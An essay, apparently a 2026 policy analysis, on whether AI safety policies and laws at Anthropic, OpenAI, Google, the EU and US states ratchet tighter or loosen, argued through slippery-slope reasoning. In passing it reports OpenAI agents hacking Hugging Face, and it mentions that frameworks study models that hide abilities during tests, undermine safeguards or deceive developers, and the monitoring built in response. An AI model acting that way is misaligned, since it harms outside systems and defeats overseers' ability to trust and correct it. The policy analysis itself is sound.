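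The timing of some smaller changes is uncomfortable too. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It explained that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely than an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days late. It then doubled the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left too little time to improve them. The three-day delay hardly matters, and less frequent but better tests may well be safer.

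The July 2026 revision could matter more. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The company clarified that it won't count a steady or slowing rate, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway progress. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace is so close to a doubling that the exact wording could decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

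### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2023 version limited the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the risk down to medium. Fortune (2025) therefore made the change look larger than it was when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

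Other changes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are easier to classify. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said needs solutions across society and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear risks and self-replication into a category for further research. It began tracking AI self-improvement separately and studying whether models hide their abilities during tests or undermine their safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better organized but "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

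The 2025 version also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a less careful rival's release. Because OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, critics can check whether its use becomes routine. The company's main changes in 2026 tightened its rules.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for code that models write, and automated monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. In August the company required this monitoring only for training, for evaluations and for its Astra models. By November it covered all internal uses of models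 with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that four outside organisations, including METR, have begun assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

This looks like a small version of Higgs's ratchet, because the pause ended after two weeks but the monitoring stayed and spread. However, four months is a short time, and a 20% cost gives OpenAI a lasting reason to cut back the monitoring once people have forgotten the incident.

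OpenAI has also been slower to change its written rules than its practice. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. At the end of that month, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to set down its new training practices. Until it finishes, outsiders have less in writing to hold it to. They also don't know how many people are applying the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

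Google has also both loosened and tightened its rules. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped those prohibitions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a Google colleague wrote that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In the same week, Google tightened its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of the other two companies' policies, by recommending stronger security and addressing models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

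So Google started watching for manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which is hard to explain if companies only follow each other in loosening their rules. The stronger evidence for a ratchet is that all three companies now make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. Once a company has made a promise conditional, it will find it hard to make it unconditional again while any rival refuses to match it. Here too, the companies could have reached this position separately, because they all face the same competition.

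### Changes in AI law

Legislators also revise AI rules, though laws are harder to change than company policies. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in. The rules for general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these by up to sixteen months, to December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Rules for AI inside products such as machinery would start in August 2028, a year later than planned. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on these dates. They also agreed to ban apps that make fake nude pictures of people without their consent, so the same package loosened some rules and tightened others.

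If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can argue for another postponement on the same grounds and cite the earlier delay as a precedent. They won't have that argument if the standards are ready.

California rejected a large step before taking a smaller one. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to explain any significant change to it within 30 days. The state's recommendations this November go further and include independent testing. An opponent of regulation can reasonably see this as a slippery slope, but many of the campaigners asking for independent testing had already wanted SB 1047, and they might be asking for testing now even if SB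 53 had failed.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to loosen its framework quietly, but doesn't forbid it. The law might even encourage loosening, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. It took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic weakened its main promise the next month. The timing is little evidence that the law was the cause, since Anthropic gave a different reason and says it handles SB 53's requirements in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

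New York's RAISE Act shows how one law can make another easier to pass while also limiting it. The legislature passed a version that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A voluntary step can lead to a compulsory one because legislators can point out that companies already do what the law would require.

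The clearest extension of federal AI rules was completely reversed. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

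Congress has considered many proposals since then and passed few. In September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, while PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The White House has also taken a small step. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages all companies in the industry to let outside evaluators work inside them.

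### The argument that modest rules will grow

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed that Congress limit the speed of AI development and require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside AI companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which companies control the rules meant to control them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that AI companies may want rules to keep out new competitors.

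The suspicion has a good historical basis. From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it let no new company join the major national carriers. Rules with fixed costs can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on them, while a company with $50 million spends 10%.

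Whether Amodei's plan would do this depends on whom it covers. A duty that applied only to the largest companies wouldn't burden small ones, and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would help the small ones catch up. The power to block training is more worrying, because an established company with good connections in Washington might find it easier to get approval. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to read the details carefully, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits, on the same day as Anthropic. This doesn't settle the matter, since both are established companies too.

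Sacks had made a more explicit slippery slope argument in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models.

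His prediction is plausible. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about the rate of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes about seven million chip-hours and costs $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. If the price of computing halves, the run will cost $7 million. But nobody has to take another step for his prediction to come true, so the case is closer to van der Burg's polluted stream than to a slippery slope, and Congress can prevent that outcome when it drafts the bill. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare more start-ups, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less computation than that. Adding a minimum revenue, like the one in California's law, would protect start-ups without raising the threshold.

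Others fear state control more than capture. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes it as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. That objection is to the bill itself and doesn't depend on a slippery slope. The bill does show that the feared outcome already has supporters in Congress, before any modest federal law has passed. This is evidence that someone would push for further control after a modest law, but also that they would do so without one.

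*Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, part of a blog version of Volokh's article on The Volokh Conspiracy, offers four questions that opponents of state control can use to judge whether a modest law risks leading to stricter ones. Volokh asks what information, tools, experience and legal power the government would gain, and what each would make easier. Officials would learn from risk assessments which companies are training powerful models, and would gain experience from having evaluators inside the companies. The power to block training would let them stop a training run, which the other two measures would not, and a later administration could use that power far more often than Amodei intends. Opponents therefore have a much better slippery slope argument against the power to block training than against the assessments.

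The same questions apply to deregulation. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* warns that a bill letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules would create a mechanism for much broader deregulation. Here, too, the concern is that a legal power would outlast its first use. A company that relaxes its own safeguards may likewise gain money and tools that make it easier to relax them further.

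The evidence so far is mixed, both for a ratchet toward tighter rules and for one toward looser rules. Regulation has spread from California to New York and may soon go further, which supports the fear that one law leads to another. But Trump cancelled Biden's order, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the EU postponed many of its rules, so reversals and refusals have not been rare. Companies have weakened some of their most important promises while taking on new duties to disclose. All of this has happened in about three years, whereas Higgs was describing changes over decades. Airline rules that looked permanent for forty years ended when Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

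Overly strict rules may also be easier to recover from than overly loose ones. Airlines faced new competitors soon after deregulation, while nobody can recall a stolen model. But a government that controlled the most powerful AI might use it to stay in power, and that could be just as hard to undo. People who fear excessive regulation should therefore say which outcome they mean, because a permanent dictatorship justifies much more caution than a shortage of start-ups.

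### Good first steps that fail

Fear of a slippery slope can itself do harm by blocking a rule that most people want. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. Suppose 40% of legislators support a duty to report AI incidents, 30% like it but fear it will lead to licensing, and 30% oppose it. The duty has 70% support on its merits, but if the fearful legislators vote against it, it gets 40% and fails. It would pass if a guarantee against licensing won over slightly more than a third of the fearful legislators.

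Sacks's October post fits this description. He rejected a bill because of where it would lead, though he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable. The public might accept a first step too. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But people who agree on guardrails in general may disagree about every specific one. Congress also has other reasons not to act. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about competition from China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe.

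One remedy is a fixed limit that rules out the feared end state. Volokh's example is a constitutional right to own guns that still permits some regulation. Once voters trust the courts to prevent confiscation, they have less reason to oppose registration. He also warns that the right might change attitudes and eventually lead judges to strike down registration too. AI companies have no comparable right to train models, and a later Congress could repeal any statute that promised never to require licences.

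The president's veto may also limit how far AI rules tighten over the next two years. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that because any bill has to survive a veto, Congress has a chance to pass light regulation that addresses the main concerns. An opponent of heavy regulation who accepts a modest law now can expect Trump to block a much stronger one until January 2029. After that, whether a veto still protects them depends on who wins the presidential election.

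Legislators can also pair concessions so that each side wins something. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh distinguishes this from an ordinary compromise. Passing a mild gun law instead of a strict one is still a win for gun control and might encourage supporters to ask for more. Combining a new restriction with the repeal of an old one gives neither side that momentum. For AI, Congress could pass a law that requires independent testing of the strongest models and bars states from adding their own tests. Volokh asks whether such deals can last, since a future legislature might keep one half and repeal the other.

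A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. Expiry dates aren't always this effective. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing some of them until 2020. Expiry dates suit AI rules better than most other rules, because a threshold that makes sense today may be out of date in two years, and legislators would have to review it. The risk is that a deadlocked Congress lets a useful safeguard lapse just as models become more dangerous. Congress could reduce that risk by giving an early expiry date only to the strongest powers, such as the power to block training.

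Companies could set expiry dates when they loosen their own rules. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because of a rival's release, it could restore the safeguard automatically after six months unless it shows again that the rival's system is still available and lacks comparable protection.
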